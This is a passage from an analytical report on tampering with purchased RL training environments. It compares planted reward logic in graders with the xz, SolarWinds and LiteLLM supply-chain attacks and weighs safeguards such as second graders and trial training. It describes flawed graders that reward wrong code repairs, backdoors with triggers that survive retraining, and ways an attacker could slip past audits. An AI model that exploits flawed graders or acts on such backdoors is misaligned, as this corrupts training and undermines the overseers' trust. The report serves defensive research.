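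Accidental flaws in graders are so common that a flawed grader usually has a plausible innocent explanation, even after someone has read it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used language models to write wrong repairs for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the repairs, the graders for 22.4 per cent of the tasks accepted one that behaved differently from the correct repair. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure averaged 57.8 per cent over three runs. The number of flaws found in a set of tasks therefore depends on how capable the searcher is.

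Rajan also examined 873 successful attempts used to train an open coding model. Of these, 19.4 per cent gave a different answer from the correct repair in a situation the task described. A model that reviewed the differences classified 60 attempts (6.9 per cent of the 873) as wrong and the other differing attempts as harmless or unclear. No person checked these classifications, and a second model flagged more repairs as wrong.

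One of the wrong repairs removed two security checks from a login system, including the check for an encrypted connection. It passed the tests, so it became an example for the model to imitate. Someone trying to teach a model to write insecure code would want such an example, but nothing suggests that anyone planned this one.

Because accidental flaws are so common, finding a flaw is weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose a collection of 10,000 tasks contains 2,000 with accidental flaws, and an attacker adds 200 more with planted flaws. If the two kinds look alike, a flawed task chosen at random has only a 1 in 11 chance of being one of the attacker's. A judging model may not be able to tell them apart either. An earlier study that Rajan cites found that one such model detected malicious repairs with only 55.4 per cent accuracy.

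The xz investigators had much better evidence of intent because the attacker had hidden so much. The attacker disguised the backdoor as test data, made it check for debugging tools and made its second version harder to analyse. Freund still considered whether somebody else had taken over the committer's computer, but he thought this less likely because the committer had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists for weeks.

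An attacker who plants a reward bonus for full stops doesn't need to hide it, because it can be called a style rule and may well have started as one. Investigators would learn more from the author's actions than from the code. It would be suspicious if the author had restored the bonus after a reviewer removed it, or had added it after the final review.

A pattern across several of an author's tasks is also useful evidence, but it can mislead. Suppose an accidental flaw has a 5 per cent chance of favouring one particular habit. If an author has 20 flawed tasks, the chance that at least five favour that habit is about 1 in 390. If a vendor checks 1,000 such authors, two or three innocent ones will probably show the pattern. Authors who copied the same faulty template would show it more often.

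### Rolling back software and rolling back a model

Most users of xz only had to install a different version. Linux Compatible reported updates or advisories for Debian's testing branch, Gentoo, Arch, Kali and Fedora. It was harder to decide which older version to trust. On the day of Freund's warning, one developer asked whether any release before 5.6.0 would be safe. Liguori (2024) replied in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma* that he wouldn't trust the older archives on the project's website either, because the attacker had the signing key and could have altered them. Collin later said that only he had access to the original website, but users couldn't have known that at the time.

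In the same email discussion, Delalande (2024) hoped that a recent series of Linux kernel patches involving the attacker would get extra scrutiny. The equivalent for a vendor would be to recheck every task and shared library that a dishonest contributor had touched, including those that drew no complaints.

PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM versions, and LiteLLM's maintainers replaced their access tokens, but copies survived on users' machines. After McMahon deleted the malicious files from his laptop, he reopened his code editor, which triggered the package again. FutureSearch advises users to clear their package caches and treat every credential on an affected machine as stolen.

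Copies of the xz backdoor have lasted much longer. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) found it in 12 Debian images and in others built on them, more than 35 in total. Four of these were the latest version their publishers offered. Docker Hub has no index of which images derive from a given one, so Binarly had to compile a list of likely candidates by hand. It checked only a small part of the registry's nearly 12 million repositories and did not look for images built on the ones it found.

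Removing malicious code doesn't always undo its effects. FireEye worked with Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy to trigger a shutdown feature in the SUNBURST backdoor, but this did not remove the intruders from networks they had already entered.

The same problem is worse for a trained model. Deleting an environment stops it from affecting later training, but the model keeps what it has already learned there. No lab is publicly known to have rolled back a model because of a tampered environment, so any account of what recovery would involve has to be inferred from how training works.

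The most thorough remedy is to return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, from before the environment entered training. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, the lab saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the altered environment first appeared at step 430. The lab would have to go back to step 400 and repeat 60 per cent of the run. Because training involves chance, the new model would be somewhat different, and the lab would have to evaluate it again. If the lab had deleted the earlier checkpoints to save space, it would have to restart the run.

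The lab also needs records of which runs used the environment. If it has used one model's successful attempts to train others, it has to trace those models too. Binarly had a similar problem with images built on other images, but a lab at least owns all the models it needs to trace.

Retraining would make little sense for a habit as harmless as the full stops. The lab could reward comments without them for a while and check whether the habit fades. A behaviour with a trigger is harder to remove. Further training on clean tasks left the backdoor in *Malice in Agentland* almost unchanged, and Lamerton and Roger cite an earlier study in which training against a backdoor could hide it instead of removing it. A lab that has found the altered grader might know the trigger and could train against it directly. It would still need to test for related behaviour, because the model may have learned something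 broader than the attacker intended.

The lab would also have to repair the grader before using the environment again. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong repairs, but 61.9 per cent of those tests also rejected the correct repair. A judging model then classified seven faulty tasks as fixed, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one was.

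## Which software safeguards carry over to environments

A lab can't simply delete what a model has learned from a tampered environment, so it has even more reason than a software user to keep tampering out. Most of the safeguards software companies have developed against tampering would also work on environments. But they mainly protect an honest vendor's work from other people, so the lab also has to check what each grader rewards, in case the vendor or one of its contributors wrote a dishonest one.

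Nobody is publicly known to have tested these safeguards against planted reward logic, so any estimate of their value rests on how they work and how well they would have protected against the software compromises.

### Review by two people

Many software projects don't accept a change until a second person has approved it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades how well suppliers guard against tampering. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025, added a set of levels for source code, the highest of which requires review by two people (SLSA, 2025).

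SLSA's *Source* requires two people trusted by the organisation to agree to each change, and the author can be one of them. If the author edits the change during the review, the reviewer has to approve the new version. An approval for one repository doesn't count in another.

This rule alone would probably not have stopped any of the three attacks. Collin could have objected to Tan's test files, but he would have had little evidence against them, and the altered build file was never in the repository. SolarWinds' source code was clean, and the LiteLLM attackers uploaded their packages straight to PyPI. The rule is better suited to attacks like the one on SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, in which a contractor with repository access added code that redirected cryptocurrency to themselves. According to SLSA, a second reviewer could have caught that change.

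A contractor who writes graders is in much the same position as the SushiSwap contractor. The rule also hinders an intruder who has stolen only one employee's login. But SLSA does not address reviewers who collude with the author, approve changes without reading them or miss a well-disguised fault. An attacker who controls two accounts can also approve their own work, so a vendor that hires quickly and remotely needs to know that the author and reviewer of a change are different people.

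Exceptions to the review rule create further gaps. SLSA describes a project that exempts documentation from review, which lets an attacker submit a program disguised as a documentation file. A vendor might also exempt fixtures or answer tables. Automation is a bigger problem, because SLSA lets organisations permanently exempt a "trusted robot", a program that no single person can influence, although its list of threats recommends two reviewers for robots' changes too. If a vendor generates tasks automatically, as SWE-rebench does, this exemption could cover nearly every grader, even though the program that generates the tasks uses repositories that outsiders can edit.

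The main drawback of a second reader is the time required. At half an hour per task, reviewing a contract of 2,500 tasks would take 1,250 hours, or about 31 weeks of full-time work.

### Building the image more than once

Reproducible builds can reveal a change made during the build, which review can't. They produce bit-for-bit identical output from the same inputs, so a second party can build the image on its own machine and compare the digests. If the digests differ, someone has to find out why.

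Rebuilding the software from source on a second machine and comparing the results would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, unless the attackers also controlled that machine. It would also have exposed the LiteLLM packages of March 2026, which didn't match the repository, but only if someone had made the comparison before installing them. A distribution that rebuilt xz from the release archive would have got the same backdoored library every time, but recreating the archive from the repository would have revealed the extra build file.

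SolarWinds now builds its products in parallel, using a system it presented in June 2022. The company describes three environments for the system, called standard, validation and security. It creates the machines for a single task and destroys them afterwards, so malware like SUNSPOT has no permanent server to stay on. Computer Weekly adds that the system records every step and that SolarWinds decided to release parts of it as open source.

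SolarWinds now runs three parallel builds and compares the results, so an attacker would have to alter the builds in the same way to avoid a mismatch. However, SolarWinds runs all of them, so its customers still have to trust the company. Parallel builds would not have stopped the xz attack, because all three would have started from the same malicious archive. They also would not have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM, which bypassed the project's build.

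A lab can get a stronger check by building the vendor's image itself, because an intruder would then have to compromise two companies. SLSA warns that independent rebuilds are often impractical for closed-source software, because the owner must either share its code with outsiders or pay for several separate build systems. David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation told Cybersecurity Dive that closed-source software would take longer to adopt reproducible builds. Closed source is less of an obstacle for environments if the lab already receives the task files.

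Making the builds repeatable is harder. A recipe that installs the newest version of a package can produce different images from one day to the next without any tampering. Until the vendor fixes this, the lab can compare the two images file by file, starting with the programs the grader uses. Even a perfect match doesn't rule out a poisoned dependency, because both machines will have downloaded the same package.

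### Signed provenance

Checking a provenance record takes less work than repeating the build. The build service writes and signs the record, which lists what it built, the source it used and the instructions it followed. For the date library, the lab would expect the vendor's usual service to have built the image from the approved version of the task, using the approved instructions. The lab's software can reject any image whose record shows something else, or whose digest doesn't match the one in the record.

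The in-toto standard provides a format for signed claims about any step in making software, and the SLSA standard specifies which claims a supplier needs to make. NYU Secure Systems Lab's *In the Shadow of SolarWinds, in-toto Releases its First Major Version* (2021) announced in-toto 1.0 about six weeks after the SolarWinds attack became public. in-toto's *Specifications* lists 1.0 as the stable version of both the original specification and a newer framework for signed claims, though the in-toto project says this framework is still under development.

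SLSA has three levels for builds. At Level 1 a provenance record exists but is easy to forge. At Level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs it. At Level 3 the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the builds' own commands. SLSA gives the example of a malicious build that waits on a shared machine and swaps another build's source files, much as SUNSPOT did. Giving each build its own virtual machine prevents this, although an administrator of the service might still be able to interfere.

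Provenance would have worked best against the LiteLLM attack in March. The attackers bypassed the project's release process, so a customer who required a record from that process would have rejected the malicious versions. Provenance would probably not have helped in October, when LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the malicious release. For xz, a requirement to build releases on a hosted service would have forced Tan to put the altered build file in the repository, where other people could have seen it, though they might not have understood it.

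A small vendor can reach SLSA Level 2 by using a suitable hosted service. Level 3 usually requires major changes to the service. Neither level covers the packages inside the image, which need their own provenance. SLSA's developers are still working on separate levels for dependencies.

### Pinned dependencies and a waiting period

Pinning a dependency means installing one exact version of it until someone deliberately chooses another. An earlier version of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* recommends pinning by digest instead of version number. In the Trivy attack, the attackers redirected existing version labels, but a project that had pinned the component by digest would have kept receiving the old file.

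Pinning doesn't help someone who chooses a malicious version, so the vendor can also wait before adopting new releases. Waiting gives other users and security researchers time to find problems. The length of the wait matters a great deal:

| Malicious release | Time until discovery or removal | Would a 7-day wait have been enough? | Would a 60-day wait have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About two and a half hours | Yes | Yes |
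| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour and 44 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| xz 5.6.0 | 34 days | No | Yes |
| SolarWinds Orion | Nearly nine months | No | No |

Waiting also delays security fixes. A vendor can make exceptions for urgent ones, but that gives an attacker a reason to describe a malicious release as urgent. Old packages are less of a problem in environments than in most software because environments normally run in isolated containers. Many coding tasks need old packages anyway, since the task starts from an old version of a repository.

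A waiting period wouldn't work for the environments themselves, because it depends on somebody else using the release first and noticing a problem. If a lab is the only customer for an environment, nobody else will be using it during the week the lab waits.

### Accurate records of a dishonest grader

Suppose an engineer at the vendor adds a bonus for comments that end with a full stop, and a colleague approves it as a style rule. The vendor pins every dependency and builds the image from the approved source. Two machines produce the same digest, and the signature is valid. The image passes every check because it is what the vendor made, and the lab trains its model on the bonus.

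Provenance proves only that an artefact came from a particular source, so it can't protect customers from a malicious producer. SLSA states that it does not address organisations that deliberately produce malicious software, and it offers no solution when the software is closed-source. Customers need another reason to trust a producer, such as a large community that reads the code, or the producer's fear of legal trouble and a ruined reputation. SLSA calls the decision to trust a producer "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

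Most commercial environments have no such community of readers. Vendors have reputations to protect, but a contractor hired for a few weeks has less to lose.

Provenance still gives some protection against a dishonest contributor. A reliable history of who changed what lets investigators find that person's other work, and may deter someone who fears dismissal or prosecution. But the history is of little use until investigators suspect a grader, and to find a planted bonus, someone has to examine what earns a reward.

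### Graders that the vendor doesn't control

A lab can buy the prompts, files and simulated software from a vendor but write the graders itself. A dishonest contributor, a dishonest vendor or an intruder at the vendor would then not control the score directly. Writing graders for 2,500 tasks at two hours each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work for one person. The lab may also lack the expertise to write graders for specialised tasks, which is partly why it hired the vendor.

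Having a language model rewrite the graders would be faster but could introduce new faults. When Rajan had a model write tests to block wrong repairs, most of the tests also rejected the correct repair.

An easier option is to keep the vendor's tests but have the lab's own code calculate the reward from their results. In the leap-year example, the lab could give a reward of 1 to every repair that passes all the tests and 0 to the rest, which would remove a separate bonus for full stops. This doesn't help if a test itself accepts a wrong repair or fails comments that lack a full stop.

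Rewriting the grader doesn't make the prompt safe. In the poisoned tasks in *Backdoors in RLVR*, the harmful request is in the prompt, so a lab that wrote its own answer check would still reward harmful answers. It would also need to read the prompts, or score the harmful part of the answer separately.

The lab can also have someone else write a second grader, run it and the vendor's grader on the same attempts, and investigate disagreements. A second grader that scores only correctness would give 1 to every working repair, while the vendor's gave some of them 1.1. The lab would see the difference if it compared the scores and not just whether each attempt passed.

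Using a second grader helps reviewers choose which attempts to read. Suppose planted logic in the first grader wrongly passes 50 out of 10,000 attempts, and the two graders disagree about another 300 for innocent reasons. If the second grader rejects all 50, a reviewer who reads 20 of the disagreements at random has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. Without the second grader, the reviewer would have to read about 600 attempts at random for the same chance.

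The graders need to be independent for this to work. If they use the same altered test program, they will make the same mistake, so the second should run in a separate image with different software. Using different authors or different language models also helps. A second grader costs more to write, but the lab can save computing time by running it on only a sample of attempts.

### Trial training on one vendor's tasks

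Before using a vendor's tasks in an expensive training run, a lab can test them without first reading the graders. It trains a small model on those tasks alone, so that no other training dilutes their effect, and compares the model's behaviour before and after. If the share of its comments ending with a full stop rises from 30 to 90 per cent, for example, the lab has a reason to examine the graders.

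It still has to notice the change, but harmless tasks also change a model's habits. Comparing the model with a second copy trained on similar tasks from another vendor can help. A habit that appears in only one of the two is more suspicious, though it may only reflect a vendor's house style.

The trial could easily miss a behaviour with a secret trigger, since the lab wouldn't know what to type. A clean result on a small model can also be misleading, as the attack in *Malice in Agentland* worked only about half as often on the smallest model as on the larger ones. If the tasks are too hard for the small model to solve, it may learn nothing from them. An attacker could also run the same trial beforehand and keep only the changes that it doesn't reveal.

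If computing costs fell in proportion to model size, Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task would drop to $24 per task for a model one hundredth as large. At that rate, 2,500 tasks would cost $60,000. The actual saving would be smaller because running the simulated software costs about the same for a model of any size.

These checks on rewards would not have stopped the xz, SolarWinds or LiteLLM attacks, which did not involve a reward. The checks most resemble how Freund found the xz backdoor by accident, when he measured how sshd behaved and saw something he couldn't explain.

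### Binary files and version records

A lab can refuse any binary file unless the vendor explains where it came from and how to recreate it. For example, the vendor might supply a small program that generates a damaged spreadsheet for a test, and the lab would run the program and check that the result is identical to the file the vendor delivered.

This rule could have stopped the xz attack. A reviewer could have asked Tan for the program that generated the replacement test files and run it to see whether the files were really reproducible. The project would first have had to replace its older handmade test files or grant exceptions for them. The rule would not have stopped the other two attacks, because the SolarWinds attackers replaced readable source code and the malicious LiteLLM packages contained Python files.

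SLSA's milder rule requires a readable view of changes to text files but only recommends one for other files, such as a rendering of an image along with its embedded data. A strict ban would exclude many legitimate tasks, since photographs and recordings may have no program that recreates them. The lab could accept these from a known source and convert them to a standard format, which removes some kinds of hidden content. Neither rule would reveal a wrong entry in an answer table, since the table is already readable.

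The lab also needs to know which environment versions it used. For each run, a tamper-evident log can record the digests of the image, task files and grader, and the training steps that used them. Each entry includes a digest of the previous entry, so an altered entry no longer matches the digest in the next one. Someone outside the training team keeps a copy of the latest digest, because otherwise an insider could rewrite the whole log undetected.

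Such a log could expose a lab insider who ran an unapproved grader, though it wouldn't stop an attack. The lab would also be able to use it to identify which models to examine after discovering a bad environment. If graders run on separate servers, the log has to include the grader version on each server throughout the run, as measured by a system that the servers' administrators don't control.

The log needs little storage, since a common type of digest takes 32 bytes and three digests for each of 10,000 tasks take up less than a megabyte. The effort goes into connecting the log to every system that can change an environment.

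### What IAPS and Forethought propose

Banerjee and Aarne, in their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommend several layers of protection. The first is infrastructure security, in which labs would keep training data in storage that nobody can overwrite, require several people to approve changes, recheck digests regularly and log every modification. They also want labs to scrutinize data from outside suppliers more closely. They say researchers still need to work out how a supplier can credibly prove the data's integrity, perhaps through records of everyone who handled it.

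For the models themselves, they suggest recording much more, potentially including the weights and training data at every step, which they expect to create serious storage problems. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving them at each of 1,000 steps would take 2 petabytes. Starting with a log of environment versions would take far less storage.

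The next layer is data auditing, which means filtering out poisoned material and tracing a model's behaviour back to the data that caused it. Labs could test their filters on known malicious samples, and a filter that misses them may have been sabotaged. Banerjee and Aarne are pessimistic about filtering internet text. They calculate that an attacker could defeat a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text by adding enough of it to make up 0.00029 per cent of a very large model's training data.

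Filtering should work better on purchased environments than on web pages, because anyone can publish more pages but a contributor is paid to write a limited number of tasks. If an attack requires 200 poisoned tasks to get through and the lab catches 90 per cent of those submitted, the attacker would have to submit 2,000, most of a 2,500-task contract. After catching the first few, the lab would also know which supplier to investigate.

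The third layer is model auditing, which automatically tests the model's behaviour and internal activity at every saved checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that behavioural tests alone would find a hidden backdoor, so they recommend combining tests of the model's internals with audits of its training data. They also recommend monitoring deployed models in case all of this fails.

Forethought describes three levels of protection. Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model, audits its models and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. The record lets auditors search the data itself and prevents an attacker from adding material that nobody knows about. Plan B leaves out the record, and Plan C relies on audits alone. Forethought expects Plan B to be insufficient in the long run and recommends it only until a company can adopt Plan A.

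For reinforcement learning, the record would have to include the graders, attempts and scores as well as the prompts, so that the lab could rescore old attempts.

Forethought, whose main purpose is to guide research, proposes contests in which one team poisons a model and another tries to detect it. The attackers gradually gain advantages, such as the ability to study the defenders' filters, until they win, and then the defenders improve their methods. Labs could measure how well the safeguards for purchased environments work in the same way. Banerjee and Aarne suggest running such exercises on separate test systems to avoid damaging a real training run.

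### Contracts and government guidance

SLSA suggests that customers make its requirements part of their contracts with vendors, or ask for certification by an independent auditor. A lab's contract could require a vendor of environments to sign its builds and have two people review each change. It could also give the lab the right to receive the source files and rebuild the image.

The commentary in SC Media proposes further terms for companies that buy AI security evaluations. The evaluator would keep a dated record of the environment version and settings for every run. It would notify customers of a serious defect in any configuration they had used, even if it found the defect during another customer's test. On request, it would also identify which past runs the defect had affected. The same terms would suit purchased training environments equally well. A vendor that found an altered grading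 library in one lab's project would have to warn the other labs that had received it.

Banerjee and Aarne write that AI integrity has no equivalent of RAND's framework for protecting model weights from theft. They recommend that NIST develop voluntary standards for frontier developers, covering the origin of data, access controls, approval by several people and monitoring for insider threats. The standards would have three levels, designed to resist attackers with budgets of up to $1 million, up to $10 million and close to $1 billion. NIST already has general guidance for software makers, the Secure Software Development Framework, and they can use SLSA to measure their progress towards it.

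### Cost, secrecy and speed

Checking a task can be expensive compared with its price, but it adds little to the lab's total spending on the task. At $100 an hour, a half-hour review costs $50, a quarter of the price of a $200 task, and a two-hour rewrite of the grader would double the price. The lab usually spends more on computing for a task than on buying it, so the review adds only 1 to 2 per cent to the total cost of a typical task and the rewrite 5 to 8 per cent. A vendor with thin margins therefore has more reason to object to the cost than the lab, which could pay for the checks itself.

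Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a vendor may not want to hand over its source files or reveal who its experts are, since the lab could copy the tasks or hire the experts. SLSA allows contributors to use pseudonyms, so as a compromise the vendor could give each author a permanent code name. A lab that found a suspicious grader could then check the same author's other tasks without learning the person's identity. The vendor would still have to make sure that no author had more than one code name.

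Labs also need to keep some details of their checks secret, because explaining exactly why a task failed would help an honest vendor improve but would also teach a dishonest one how to pass. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing knowledge of a lab's filters among several teams, though they acknowledge that this makes the filters harder to improve and concentrates knowledge in a few people. They also propose a government-led centre where AI developers could share information about attacks with legal protection. Without something like this, competing labs may not tell each other about a bad supplier.

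Delay may be the most serious obstacle to these safeguards, because environments lose value as models improve. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of their measures would slow development, so companies may not adopt them. Labs will sometimes accept a delay, as Anthropic did with its freeze of about a month, but Anthropic had already found serious faults. Automatic checks of digests, signatures and pinned versions take little time once set up, so a lab could apply them to everything. It could reserve slower checks, such as a second grader or trial training, for new vendors, shared grading libraries and a random sample of other tasks.

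### Who each safeguard would stop

An honest vendor can guard against most of an intruder's routes by combining source review, repeated builds and signed provenance, but no similar combination of software safeguards protects buyers from a dishonest vendor.

The ratings in the table are estimates based on how each safeguard works. They assume that people apply the safeguards properly, that the lab does the second build itself, and that the second grader runs in a separate image. "Most" and "some" refer to the routes open to an attacker in that position. "Tracing" means that the safeguard helps only after someone has discovered the attack.

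| Safeguard | Dishonest contributor | Dishonest vendor | Intruder in an honest vendor | Poisoned dependency | Insider at the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by two people | Some | None | Some | None | Some, if the lab reviews its own changes |
| Reproducible builds | None | None | Most | None | Some, if another team repeats the conversion |
| Parallel builds at the vendor | None | None | Some | None | None |
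| Signed provenance | Tracing | None | Some | Some, if the packages have it too | Some, if the lab signs converted images |
| Pinned dependencies and a waiting period | None | None | None | Most | None |
| Graders written by the lab | Most | Most | Most | None | None |
| Second independent grader | Most | Most | Most | Most | Some, if another team runs it |
| Trial training of a small model | Some | Some | Some | Some | None |
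| Refusal of unexplained binary files | Some | Some | Some | None | None |
| Tamper-evident version records | Tracing | Tracing | Tracing | Tracing | Some |
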